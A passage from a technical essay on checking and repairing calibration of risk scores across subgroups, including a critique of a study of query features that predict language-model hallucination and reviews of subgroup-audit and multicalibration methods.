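Hu calls Llama near-perfectly calibrated on harmful texts, but the last column suggests that this is a coincidence. Llama flags nearly everything with a confidence of about 0.90, which happens to match the 92% of harmful texts that it flags. The last column uses one mean confidence per model for both kinds of text, about 0.90 for Llama and 0.81 for OLMo. (Adding the pooled ECE to the accuracy gives these values, if the model is overconfident throughout.) These values and the error rates are enough to reproduce all four ECEs to within 0.04.

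If recalibration lowered Llama's confidence to its overall accuracy of 0.54 for both kinds of text, the overall calibration error would vanish, but the ECE on harmful texts would rise from 0.03 to about 0.39. The ECE on harmful texts alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a moderator. The pooled ECE doesn't have this problem, and it shows real overconfidence in both models, at 0.368 for Llama and 0.127 for OLMo.

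Splitting the texts by the model's verdict would be more useful, because a moderation team knows the verdict when it has to act. The published error rates imply that Llama is right about 52% of the texts it flags and 66% of the texts it doesn't. For OLMo, the figures are 82% and 63%. These percentages hold only where half the texts are harmful, which is a far higher share than on most sites.

Features that come after the outcome, or that depend on it, cause a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose exactly 30% of the comments scored 0.30 break the rules, and users report half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Then 68% of the reported comments with that score break the rules, against 19% of the unreported ones. This difference isn't an error in the score, because the reports carry information that the model didn't have when it scored the comments.

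The extreme version of this problem is a group made up of the cases a model got wrong. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* by choosing groups from recorded features that practitioners might consider sensitive. A safe rule is to define groups using only information that was available when the model produced the score.

### Strata of unequal difficulty

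Cases with the feature may be harder than cases without it. Suppose a language model states a confidence of 0.80 on many questions, some easy and some hard, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. In English, 80% of these questions are easy, so 84% of the answers are right. In another language, only 30% are easy, so 69% of the answers are right. At equal confidence, the other language appears to lower accuracy by 15 percentage points, but accuracy is the same in both languages for each level of difficulty.

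Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, shows how much the choice of questions can matter. The study compares 16 African languages with English. Its main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 exam questions per language, professionally translated from English. Seven models answered about half as many questions correctly in the African languages as in English, and their ECE was 0.19 higher.

Grimbly then ranked the English questions by how often 5,226 other models had got them wrong, and kept only the hardest, setting the cutoff so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. ECE was then 0.09 lower in the African languages than in English. The gap changed sign because the models answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly.

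Neither figure isolates the effect of language. The first compares questions that are hard for the models with questions that are mostly easy for them. The second compares African-language questions of all kinds with English questions chosen because models fail on them, which comes close to choosing strata by the outcome. This problem is worse when the difficulty ratings come from models similar to the one being tested, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

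A compromise is to compare the languages at equal levels of English difficulty. Grimbly did this for discrimination, measured by the AUROC of the models' confidence, which was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Matching accuracy by keeping only hard English questions brought this gap close to zero, but comparing at equal English difficulty left between 54% and 91% of it. The models still answered the African-language questions less accurately at almost every difficulty level, so the questions compared weren't equally hard. A question's accuracy in English only weakly predicts its accuracy in the African languages (the correlation is 0.35).

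Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on what the analyst wants to know. The adjustment removes an artefact if two strata happen to contain different questions, but it removes part of the feature's effect if the feature itself makes questions harder. The AfriMMLU questions are translations of the same originals, so some of the extra difficulty probably comes from the language. Grimbly recommends reporting the raw difference beside the adjusted one and naming the questions and difficulty rating used for the adjustment, which seems right for other features too.

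### Telling the artefacts apart

| Artefact | Signature | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shared bins | Mean scores within the bin differ between strata, and the difference shrinks in narrower bins | Compare signed gaps in narrow bins |
| Noisy score | Parallel curves with slopes below 1, each crossing the diagonal near its own stratum's mean score | Repeat the noisy step, average the scores and see whether the difference shrinks |
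| Labels whose errors depend on the feature | Calibration is good on one measure of the outcome and poor on another | Obtain a second label with different sources of error |
| Strata defined by the outcome | Underprediction where the outcome occurred and overprediction where it did not, even for a score that is calibrated overall | Use only features known at the time of scoring |
| Unequal difficulty | The difference changes in size or sign with the choice of comparison cases | Compare cases of equal difficulty and report the raw difference too |

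A difference that passes all five checks is still only predictive. Suppose half of all answers to medical questions contain an invention, compared with a fifth of other answers, whether or not the question has a certain feature. If 80% of Present queries and 20% of Absent queries are medical, the rates of invention are 0.44 and 0.26. A score of 0.5 for medical questions and 0.2 for the rest is perfectly calibrated in both strata and correctly predicts the difference of 0.18, but removing the feature from a query would not change the chance that its answer contains an invention.

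Even perfect calibration within strata cannot show that a difference is causal. Testing this requires changing the feature and holding everything else fixed, for instance by asking the model the same questions with and without the feature.

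## The check applied to a model of hallucination risk

Watson and colleagues found that a language model hallucinates (gives plausible but false answers) more often when a question is vague or convoluted, and less often when its purpose is clear. They compared risks predicted by a regression, so poor calibration could in principle have produced the differences. They used a stratified calibration check to defend the finding against this objection. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its error rates.

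### How each query got its label

The study covers 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering data sets, in three formats. Extractive queries include a passage that contains the answer, multiple-choice queries include options, and abstractive queries include neither. Using a written rubric and five examples, GPT-4o tagged every query for 17 yes-or-no features, such as negation, rare words or pronouns with no clear referent. Under the rubric, a request for information about Tesla lacks specificity because it could mean the company, its cars or its shares, and a question about whether a stock will crash next month isn't answerable.

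Because a model may have memorised the exact wording of a public benchmark question, the researchers generated paraphrases of each query, kept the first six that were close enough to it in meaning, and had GPT-4o answer those. They gave each answer a hallucination score, weighting the verdict of a language model acting as judge at 0.6, a fuzzy text match at 0.3 and shared words at 0.1. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored above 0.5. They labelled a query Safe if none of its six answers was a hallucination, Borderline if one to three were, and Risky if four to six were. About 45% of the queries were Safe, 24% Borderline and 31% Risky.

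With these weights, the judge alone determines the label. The score is at least 0.6 if the judge finds a hallucination and at most 0.4 if it finds none, so the two text measures can never move an answer across the 0.5 threshold.

The labels closely match those from an earlier study of the same 369,837 queries. In *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) introduced HalluciBot, a model that predicts from a query alone whether the answer will be wrong. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, on each original query and five paraphrases of it, and graded the answers by text matching. The table groups their counts of wrong answers into the later study's three categories.

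| Format | Safe, Borderline, Risky (2026) | Safe, Borderline, Risky (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 69.0%, 23.0%, 8.0% | 69.0%, 23.0%, 8.0% |
| Multiple choice | 47.0%, 29.9%, 23.1% | 47.4%, 29.8%, 22.8% |
| Abstractive | 33.4%, 22.0%, 44.5% | 33.4%, 22.0%, 44.7% |

A newer model, new paraphrases and a different grader would normally change such shares by more than a few tenths of a percentage point. The later study may have reused many of the earlier labels, although it attributes the answers to GPT-4o. In that case, its risk scores would mostly describe GPT-3.5-turbo. The calibration check would still work, because it compares the scores with the labels whatever their source.

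### From labels to differences in predicted risk

The risk score is the predicted probability that a query is Risky. It comes from an ordinal logistic regression, which models the three ordered labels together:

logit P(Borderline or Risky) = η − τ₀

logit P(Risky) = η − τ₁.

Here η is the sum of the coefficients of the query's features, and τ₀ and τ₁ are cutpoints that the regression estimates. A fuller version also has terms for the data set and the format. The model assumes proportional odds, meaning that each feature's coefficient shifts both log-odds by the same amount. In the version without data set and format, Lack of Specificity has a coefficient of 0.868, which multiplies both odds by 2.38. Answerability has a coefficient of −1.106, which divides them by about three.

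The researchers then compared the predicted risks of queries with and without each feature. The shift in the table is the median predicted risk of Present queries minus that of Absent queries.

| Feature | Present | Absent | Shift in median risk | Overlap | Adjusted difference (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention Grounding | 355,044 | 13,576 | −0.59 | 0.23 | not reported |
| Answerability | 343,340 | 25,280 | −0.58 | 0.34 | not reported |
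| Lack of Specificity | 65,839 | 302,781 | +0.42 | 0.81 | +0.212, +0.199 |
| Query–Scenario Mismatch | 34,681 | 333,939 | +0.34 | 0.49 | +0.039, +0.012 |
| Excessive Details | 7,141 | 361,479 | +0.30 | 0.13 | not reported |
| Clause Complexity | 60,771 | 307,849 | +0.27 | 0.97 | +0.103, +0.083 |
| Polysemous Words | 141,646 | 226,974 | +0.10 | 1.00 | +0.014, +0.016 |

Intention Grounding means the query makes its purpose clear. A mismatch is a request the format can't satisfy, such as asking for an exact quotation when there is no passage. Polysemous words have several meanings.

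The adjusted differences account for the other features, the data set and the format. For each feature, a separate logistic regression estimates a query's propensity, its probability of having the feature given everything else recorded about it. The first method weights each query by the inverse of the probability of the tag it has. If a tenth of the queries with some profile are vague, each vague one counts ten times and each specific one about 1.1 times, so the vague and specific queries have the same mix of profiles after weighting. The second method sorts the queries into ten groups by propensity, compares those tagged Present with those tagged Absent in each group, and averages the results.

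Both methods need comparable queries with and without the feature. The overlap column gives the share of queries with a propensity between 0.05 and 0.95. Where this share was low, the researchers did not report an adjusted difference. Adjustment roughly halves the difference for Lack of Specificity and removes nearly all of it for mismatches. Part of the drop may come from comparing average differences with differences in medians.

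The paper allows either the observed Risky label or the predicted risk as the outcome in these adjusted comparisons, but does not specify which one produced the published figures. Miscalibration could distort those figures only if the outcome was the predicted risk.

### What the reliability diagrams can support

For each feature, the researchers drew one reliability curve for Present and one for Absent, with ten equal-mass bins. They describe their measure as the ECE within feature strata, but the diagrams show only one overall ECE per feature, about 0.05 to 0.06. For the dominant features, including Answerability and Lack of Specificity, they report that the direction of miscalibration doesn't reverse between the strata. They conclude from the near-diagonal curves that the shifts in predicted risk are "meaningful rather than artifacts of miscalibration".

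Sampling noise explains very little of an ECE that large. The smallest stratum contains the 7,141 queries with Excessive Details, and the noise-floor formula gives at most

0.8·√(10/7,141)·0.5 ≈ 0.015.

For the 361,479 queries without the feature, the floor is at most 0.002. These limits hold whether the researchers cut the bins before or after splitting the queries, because uneven bins can only lower the floor. Questions about the same passage are not fully independent, which raises the floors somewhat, but the overall ECE of 0.05 is about 25 times the floor for the whole data set. So the predictions must really be off by about five percentage points on average.

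An overall ECE can hide large errors on queries with a rare feature. The estimates here assume that the ECE averages over the bins of both curves and that the shift in medians is a rough guide to the difference in means. Queries with Excessive Details make up 1.9% of the total. If the model overpredicted their risk by 0.30, enough to create the whole reported shift, they would add only 0.006 to the overall ECE. Queries tagged as unanswerable make up 6.9%, and an error of 0.58 there would add 0.040, which fits within the reported values. Queries that lack specificity make up 17.9%, and an error of 0.42 there would add 0.075. That is more than the whole reported ECE, so miscalibration on these queries alone can't account for their shift. If the overall ECE instead comes from bins that mix queries with and without the feature, opposite errors could cancel and this conclusion would not follow.

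The check would be stronger if each stratum had an ECE of 0.06 or less. The difference between the two mean predictions could then be off by at most 0.12. The reported shift is larger than 0.12 for nine of the 17 features, including the first six in the table. For the other eight, including Polysemous Words and Negation, the error could be as large as the shift.

The remark about direction is somewhat reassuring, because gaps with the same sign partly cancel in the predicted difference. But a reader can't tell how much they cancel without knowing the size of each gap. For example, gaps of +0.06 and +0.01 have the same sign but still leave an error of 0.05.

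### A comparison that doesn't need the predictions

Every query had a label, so the researchers could have compared the shares of Risky queries directly. Their published rank correlations between features and labels allow a similar comparison. For a feature present in a share w of the queries, Kendall's τ converts to

D = τ·√[(1 − Σq²)/(2w(1 − w))],

where the q's are the overall shares of the three labels. To interpret D, draw one Present and one Absent query at random. D is the probability that the Present query has the riskier label, minus the probability that it has the safer one.

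For Lack of Specificity, τ is 0.256 and D is 0.38. For Answerability, τ is −0.216 and D is −0.49, and for Excessive Details, D is 0.26. Miscalibration can't explain these differences. The main associations are real in the labelled data, as the reliability diagrams were meant to show.

However, the shifts in median risk probably overstate how much the share of Risky queries differs with each feature. If each feature shifts both log-odds equally, as the regression assumes, these values of D mean that the share differs by about 0.32 for Lack of Specificity and about 0.44 for Answerability, while the median shifts were 0.42 and 0.58. A median can move further than a mean when many predictions lie near the top or bottom of the scale.

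### Why the fit nearly guarantees agreement on average

The researchers pooled the training, validation and test parts of the original data sets and report no calibration results for queries left out of the fit. Overfitting is unlikely to matter much, because the regression has only about 40 coefficients for more than 360,000 queries. A more serious limitation is that fitting the regression already forces predicted and observed risks to agree approximately in each stratum.

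An ordinary logistic regression for Risky against everything else would match the two totals exactly in both strata, because of the score equation. The ordinal version has a similar equation. Let A be a query's predicted probability of being Borderline or Risky, and B its predicted probability of being Risky. The derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to η is

- −A if the query is Safe,
- 1 − A − B if it is Borderline,
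- 1 − B if it is Risky.

In each case this is the predicted probability of a safer label than the one observed, minus the predicted probability of a riskier one. At the maximum of an unpenalised fit, these values sum to zero over the Present queries and also over the Absent ones. If all the queries in a stratum have the same predictions, the condition becomes

A·(gap for Risky) + (1 − B)·(gap for Borderline or Risky) = 0,

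where each gap is the observed share minus the predicted one. The two gaps must therefore both be zero or have opposite signs. They are zero if the feature really does shift both log-odds equally. If it doesn't, the regression compromises between them.

Suppose 1,000 Present queries include 250 Safe, 150 Borderline and 600 Risky ones, and 1,000 Absent queries include 500 Safe, 250 Borderline and 250 Risky ones. The odds of being Borderline or Risky are 3 times as high for Present queries as for Absent ones, but the odds of being Risky are 4.5 times as high. An ordinal regression on the feature alone predicts a Risky share of 0.586 for Present and 0.275 for Absent, compared with true shares of 0.600 and 0.250. The predicted difference is therefore 0.31 instead of 0.35. The regression itself has created a slight reversal, because it underpredicts the Risky share for Present queries and overpredicts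 it for Absent ones.

*Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) describes the same distinction in medical models. An ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data it was fitted to, but an ordinal model checked one category at a time generally doesn't. In the paper's simulations, models that assumed proportional odds often gave poor risk estimates when the assumption was false, even with large samples.

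The label counts suggest that the assumption fails for query format. Moving from extractive to abstractive queries multiplies the odds of being Borderline or Risky by 4.4 and the odds of being Risky by 9.3. An ordinal regression with format as its only predictor, fitted to the published counts, predicts Risky shares of 12%, 26% and 43% for extractive, multiple-choice and abstractive queries. The observed shares are 8%, 23% and 45%, so the average error is 2.7 percentage points, about half of the reported ECE. The study's own regression has many other terms, so this comparison only roughly indicates where its miscalibration comes from.

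The paper describes two ways of fitting the regression. One uses a penalty and stops training early, which would loosen the guarantee of agreement on average a little, and the other appears to use neither. With either, near-diagonal curves are weaker evidence of calibration than they seem, because the fitting method itself produces approximate agreement on average. The curves can still reveal errors at particular scores, which the fit doesn't rule out.

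Large errors at particular scores are plausible here because the regression gives each feature the same effect on the log-odds at every query length and in every format. Yet the researchers found the largest differences between Present and Absent among short, open-ended queries. They acknowledge that they did not model interactions between features.

### Errors in the labels and the tags

A reliability diagram can't show that the judge errs more often on queries with a certain feature, just as it couldn't show that moderators missed violations in sarcastic comments. Suppose someone asks a vague question and the model gives an answer that is true under one reading. If the reference answer reflects another reading, the judge may count the true answer as a hallucination, making vague questions seem riskier than they are.

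Answerability is more directly connected to the labels. The judge is told to mark an answer incorrect when the reference is missing or doesn't apply, so any query without a usable reference is likely to be labeled Risky, even if the model's answers are sensible. If GPT-4o also tends to tag such queries as unanswerable, part of the feature's apparent effect comes from the grading rule.

The researchers used 100 human-labelled items to choose the weights of the hallucination score. In a random sample of 100, about two items would have Excessive Details and about seven would be unanswerable. These are far too few to tell whether the judge errs more often on those queries. A larger human-labelled sample, drawn separately from the Present and Absent queries, would address this.

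GPT-4o's double role creates another problem. The study used it both to tag the queries and to answer them, and a model may call a question unanswerable because it doesn't know the answer itself. One of the paper's examples of an unanswerable query asks in which year Beyoncé would take a break from music, which looks like a plain question of fact. To the extent that the tag records the model's own ignorance, it will predict wrong answers well and still say little about how to word a question. (If the labels came from GPT-3.5-turbo, the two roles belong to different models, but these may well share many gaps in knowledge.)

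The researchers expect errors in the tags to make the measured effects smaller. This is right for errors unrelated to the outcome, but errors that the tags share with the answers can make the effects larger. Some of the published tags look unreliable. For example, GPT-4o tagged a question about who supervised a sting operation as containing an ambiguous word, but also wrote that the context makes the meaning clear.

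A different model could tag a sample of the queries, and people could check its tags. If the new tags substantially reduced the difference for Answerability, shared ignorance would be a likely reason for the original difference.

### How far the findings reach

The overlap check is one of the study's strengths. Because of it, the researchers did not report adjusted differences for Answerability and Intention Grounding, even though these features had the largest shifts. About 93% of the queries are answerable, and many of the rest have few comparable answerable queries. The researchers treat both features as correlates of risk and warn against interpreting them as causes.

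Lack of Specificity has much better overlap, and its adjusted difference of about 0.20 is the best-supported result on wording. But the adjustment accounts only for variables the study recorded. Vague questions may concern more obscure facts, and the propensity regression has no measure of obscurity.

The researchers also refitted the regression repeatedly, leaving out one data set each time. The signs and relative sizes of the main coefficients stayed the same, which is good evidence that no single data set produces the pattern. The researchers could also have used each refit to test calibration on the omitted data set, where the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee it, but they report only the coefficients.

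Watson and colleagues describe their evidence as quasi-causal at best. They note that they studied only English queries and one class of language model, that the judge may have systematic biases, and that nobody can change a feature like Answerability without changing what the query means. They recommend adding details such as a time or place and stating the purpose of a question. This advice is reasonable, but given these limits it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

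Two papers on QueryBandits, a system that rewrites queries, come closer to such an experiment. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses 17 linguistic features to choose how to rewrite each query. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) reports that adapting the rewrite to the query raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a multiple-choice measure from 81.4% to 88.8%, while using the same kind of rewrite for every query did about as well as no rewriting. Changing the wording can therefore change the outcome, but a rewrite usually changes several features at once, so the gain doesn't show how much any one of them matters.

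The HalluciBot study illustrates why such experiments should measure actual answers. Its researchers used a model to rewrite queries that HalluciBot had predicted would lead to a hallucination. HalluciBot reclassified 30.2% of the rewritten queries as safe when the rewriting model was given that prediction, compared with 14.8% when it wasn't. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, counting a question as right if any of five attempts was right, was 94.3% with the prediction and 92.9% without it. The share of queries reclassified as safe roughly doubled while accuracy rose only slightly, though accuracy had little room to rise.

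## Finding and repairing miscalibrated strata

The hallucination study checked calibration for 17 features chosen in advance. A model can also be miscalibrated for a group that nobody thought to check, and combining features by hand soon produces more small groups than anyone can test. Several methods instead use one part of the data to look for groups where the model might be miscalibrated, then test those groups on the rest.

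### Testing whether any subgroup is miscalibrated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, test whether a score is off by more than a chosen tolerance for any group of cases. The test uses residuals. A case's residual is its outcome minus its score, and the average residual in a group is the group's signed gap. To look for underprediction, an analyst takes these steps:

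1. Choose a tolerance, such as 0.025, and add it to every score.
2. Split the cases in two. On one part, train several models to predict the residual (now measured from the raised score) from a case's features and score.
3. Sort the other, held-out part by predicted residual, with the largest first.
4. Go down the list, multiply each case's actual residual by its predicted one, and keep a running total. Stop where the predicted residuals reach zero. The test statistic is the highest total that any of the models produces.
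5. Draw artificial outcomes from the raised scores many times and repeat step 4 each time. The test rejects if the real statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

Sorting makes a small miscalibrated group easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 held-out cases all score 0.30, but the true risk is 0.40 for 100 of them. The 10 extra outcomes put the total for all 1,000 cases only 0.7 standard deviations above its expected value. If the residual model puts those 100 cases at the top of the list, the same 10 outcomes put the total for the first 100 cases 2.2 standard deviations above its expected value. The running total climbs through the miscalibrated group and then flattens or falls. The point where it turns, called a change point, shows roughly how large the group is. The simulated threshold accounts for the many places where the total could have peaked by chance and limits false alarms to 5% in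 samples of any size.

Feng and colleagues applied the test to a random forest that predicted death within a year for patients at a San Francisco hospital. They trained it on 250,000 patients and tested it on 4,000 to 8,000 others, repeating this 40 times. Their test's rejection rate for underprediction reached 100%, more than five times that of the other tests they tried. Age and the score were the most important variables in the residual models, so the researchers drew calibration curves by age. These showed that the random forest underestimated risk for patients under 60 with scores above 40%.

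A test that doesn't reject calibration shows only that the residual models detected no miscalibration. In simulations, random forests were poor at detecting the errors of another random forest, probably because the audited model had already learned the patterns that forests detect easily. Kernel logistic regression, which fits smooth curves, did better. An auditor should therefore include residual models of a different kind from the audited model.

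Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, used the test on ADAE, the program that won a 2020 contest for recognising melanoma in photographs. On 10,982 contest images, 261 of them melanomas, the test rejected calibration in both directions, with a statistic of 127.33 for overestimated risk and 8.45 for underestimated risk. On 603 images from a New York hospital, the two statistics were nearly equal, at 9.26 and 9.51. Age was the most important feature after the score itself in all four tests.

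The running total grows with the number of cases involved as well as the size of the errors, so the two contest statistics don't mean that overestimation was 15 times as bad. The researchers also set the tolerance to zero, so with thousands of images the test could reject because of errors too small to matter. Finding the ages at which the score is too high requires a calibration curve for each age group, like the ones from San Francisco, because the importance ranking doesn't show this.

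### Searching for the groups themselves

**Learned miscalibration fields.** *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (May 2026) estimates a signed calibration gap for every possible input by averaging the residuals of similar inputs. To learn which inputs count as similar, the method trains a small neural network to map inputs so that the averaged residuals are as far from zero as possible, which separates overconfident regions from underconfident ones. A penalty stops the network from isolating single inputs, whose residuals would reflect only chance.

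The study tried this on 12 language models and four data sets, 48 combinations in all. In 18 of them, the worst region had a smoothed ECE at least 0.06 above the overall figure on test data. These regions contained 41% of the test cases on average.

Because the method searches for bad regions, it might find some in pure noise. As a control, the study shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data and repeated the whole search, 20 times for each of six combinations. The excess error in the worst region ranged from 0.049 to 0.135 with the real outcomes and from 0 to 0.063 with shuffled ones. In every combination, it was higher with the real outcomes.

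Shuffling the outcomes is a useful but imperfect control. It makes confident answers right no more often than hesitant ones, so confident answers look overconfident and hesitant ones underconfident. The method can then group inputs into regions by confidence alone, and some of those regions may be worse calibrated against the true outcomes. For the model Qwen3-8B, the excess was 0.135 with real outcomes and 0.063 with shuffled ones, and part of that 0.063 may be error that an ordinary reliability diagram would show. Drawing artificial outcomes from recalibrated confidences would be a cleaner control.

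**Trees for clinical scores.** Neher and Wolfson (August 2026) split patients into subgroups with a decision tree. For each feature, their method sorts the patients by that feature and compares the running share of all deaths with the running share of all predicted deaths. If the two shares differ by more than they do when the feature's values are shuffled, the tree splits on that feature and repeats the search in each half. Because both are shares of a total, the method would not detect a score that doubles every patient's risk.

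In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree made a false split in 4.8% of samples when the score was calibrated and split in 94% when the planted errors were large. The 94% figure looks too high for the stated errors of at most 0.5 in log-odds. Even if every untreated outcome were known, directly comparing the two halves defined by the main feature would detect the difference in at most about three quarters of samples.

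When high scores prompt treatment, the score can appear to overpredict risk, and the tree would then tend to split where treatment is most common. The tree therefore uses Neher and Wolfson's estimates of what would have happened without treatment.

Those estimates are easier to trust in the real example, the GUSTO-I heart attack trial, because the trial randomly assigned each patient to one of two drugs. Six mortality models had similar AUROCs, between about 0.78 and 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall, but the trees still found large subgroups with errors. One of the most detailed models underpredicted deaths for 5,013 patients outside the United States with a long delay before treatment and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overpredicted deaths for 5,993 lower-risk American patients. The subgroup errors mostly reappeared in held-out patients, especially in subgroups of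 at least 50.

**Local audits.** *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026) derives its groups from the outcome rather than from a model's errors. A random forest is trained to predict the outcome on a discovery sample, and cases that many of its trees group together form a "pocket". A simpler grouping based on a linear regression supplements the forest. The audit then measures each pocket's signed gap on a separate sample. The same pockets can be used to compare several models.

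The study planted errors in simulated data and measured how well the audit's flags matched the affected cases, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows results for 50,000 cases with an outcome rate of 8% and errors of five percentage points.

| Where the error was | Audit | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| In a region defined by a feature that predicts the outcome | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| In two regions, with opposite signs that cancel overall | 0.62 | 0.22 |
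| In a region defined by a feature unrelated to the outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| At one end of a feature whose risk is U-shaped | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The audit did best in 12 of the 15 scenarios of this kind when the errors were small, but in only 8 when they were twice as large. In another 17 scenarios, where the error affected only one demographic group, the audit beat the strongest alternative in 15. It does badly when the error has little to do with what predicts the outcome, because cases with and without the error then fall into the same pocket. Groupings learned from the model's residuals work better in those cases.

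The audit raised false alarms in close to 5% of samples or fewer when cases were independent. It raised false alarms about local errors in 9.1% of samples when the cases came from 150 units, such as hospitals, and cases within a unit resembled each other.

The audit of APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, found overprediction concentrated among low-risk patients. Overall, the score predicted 11.0% mortality, and 8.1% of patients died. In a low-risk subgroup with half of the stays, it predicted 5.4% and the observed rate was 2.4%. In a moderate-risk subgroup, it predicted 5.7% and the observed rate was 5.4%, so lowering every score by the same factor would have worsened calibration there. This analysis was exploratory, but the low-risk finding holds under the stricter threshold that the simulations suggest for hospital data.

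### Recalibrating each stratum separately

Once an analyst knows which stratum is miscalibrated, the simplest repair is to give each stratum its own recalibration map, since a single pooled map assigns the same corrected risk to equal scores regardless of stratum.

1. Collect cases from each stratum that played no part in training the model.
2. In each stratum g, regress the outcome on the log-odds of the score, which gives an intercept a_g and a slope b_g.
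3. Replace each score s with a new score s′, where logit(s′) = a_g + b_g·logit(s).
4. Check the new scores on further cases.

In the worked example of 2,000 queries, Present has an intercept of −0.10 and a slope of 0.86, and Absent has an intercept of 0.20 and a slope of 1.04. Recalibration lowers a Present query's score from 0.80 to 0.75, closer to the observed 0.72, and raises an Absent query's score from 0.25 to the observed 0.28. But it also lowers a Present score of 0.50 to 0.48, although 55% of those queries led to an invented answer. A straight line in log-odds can't fit every bend in the curve, and some of the bends are due to chance.

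Small strata limit what this repair can achieve. Suppose an analyst estimates a stratum's mean gap from n cases with an outcome rate of p and shifts the scores by that amount. Before the shift, the squared error of the average score is the squared true gap. Afterwards, it is on average the variance of the estimate, about p(1−p)/n. The repair therefore helps only if

|true gap| > √(p(1−p)/n).

In a stratum with 100 cases and an outcome rate of 20%, correcting a true gap smaller than 0.04 will, on average, make the scores worse.

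Separate maps also require strata that don't overlap. A woman over 65 belongs to both the women's group and the over-65 group, and a map for one group may undo the correction for the other.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration handles overlapping groups by correcting one error at a time. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed the original algorithm in 2018. In outline, it works as follows:

1. List the groups, which may overlap, and divide the scores into bins. Each pairing of a group with a bin is a cell.
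2. Compute the signed gap in every cell that has enough cases.
3. Take the cell with the largest gap and add that gap to the score of every case in it.
4. Put the changed scores into their new bins and repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

A later correction can disturb an earlier one, but the process must end, because every correction lowers the Brier score. Adding g to the scores in a cell with a signed gap of g changes the cell's mean squared error by

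−2g·mean(Y − S) + g² = −2g² + g² = −g².

If the cell holds a share w of all cases, the overall Brier score falls by w·g². With a tolerance of 0.05 and cells of at least 1% of the cases, each step lowers the Brier score by at least 0.000025. If the Brier score starts at 0.15, the repair therefore takes at most 6,000 steps.

The population of 50 men and 50 women, whose errors cancelled between the sexes, needs four corrections. The largest gaps are corrected first: the 10 men who score 0.8 have a gap of −0.4 and move to 0.4, and the 10 women who score 0.2 have a gap of +0.4 and move to 0.6. The remaining men then move from 0.2 to 0.1 and the remaining women from 0.8 to 0.9. Every score now equals the outcome rate in its group, and the Brier score has fallen from 0.16 to 0.12.

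*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) adapted this algorithm for two widely used medical scores. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict cardiovascular disease, were tested on 1,021,041 patients, and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures, was tested on 1,116,324. The subgroups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

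Before the repair, both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. Afterwards, the variance of mean calibration across the subgroups was 98.8% lower for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% lower for the fracture score. The standard deviation, which is easier to interpret, fell by about 89% and 76%, respectively.

Barda and colleagues tested the repair under favourable conditions. Every subgroup had at least 5,000 members, according to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. They held out 30% of the patients for testing, but those patients came from the same Israeli health provider as the rest. The results show that the repair works for new patients of the same kind, but not whether it would work in another country.

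Hansen and colleagues tested when multicalibration improves on ordinary training and on isotonic regression, which fits one map for everybody. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine data sets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. The table shows the smoothed ECE of the worst group in four of their comparisons.

| Data and model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
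|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Online comments, language model | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews, neural network | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall gained little or nothing from multicalibration. Badly calibrated models gained a lot, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. On images and text, multicalibration reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments, sometimes by more than half. Isotonic regression did even better for the model that detects toxic online comments.

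The medical survey figures need careful interpretation because the algorithm's results are identical for all six kinds of model, including an accuracy of 83.5%. This is probably because the selected setting gave all the training data to the algorithm and none to the model, in which case the algorithm replaced the models instead of repairing them. Small improvements are also hard to see because the error of the worst of many groups is a noisy measure.

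The main obstacle is the amount of data required. In the theory that Hansen and colleagues cite, the number of cases that is enough to guarantee a given tolerance α grows like 1/α⁴, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many cases. The number also grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Hansen and colleagues ignored groups smaller than 0.5% of the data. In a data set of 10,000, a group at that cutoff has 50 members to divide between training, repair and testing.

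Cases held out for the repair aren't available to train the model. On mortgage records, a neural network had its lowest worst-group error when 40% of the training data went to the repair, but its highest accuracy when 10% did. Accuracy differed by about two percentage points between the two splits. Using the same cases for training and repair sometimes worked, but on credit records it often raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.10.

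Searching for unknown groups requires even more data. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* points out that anyone who repairs the score in a miscalibrated group must test the repair on cases that weren't used to find the group. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first, which takes almost no computation and has no settings to tune.

### Whether to recalibrate before asking why

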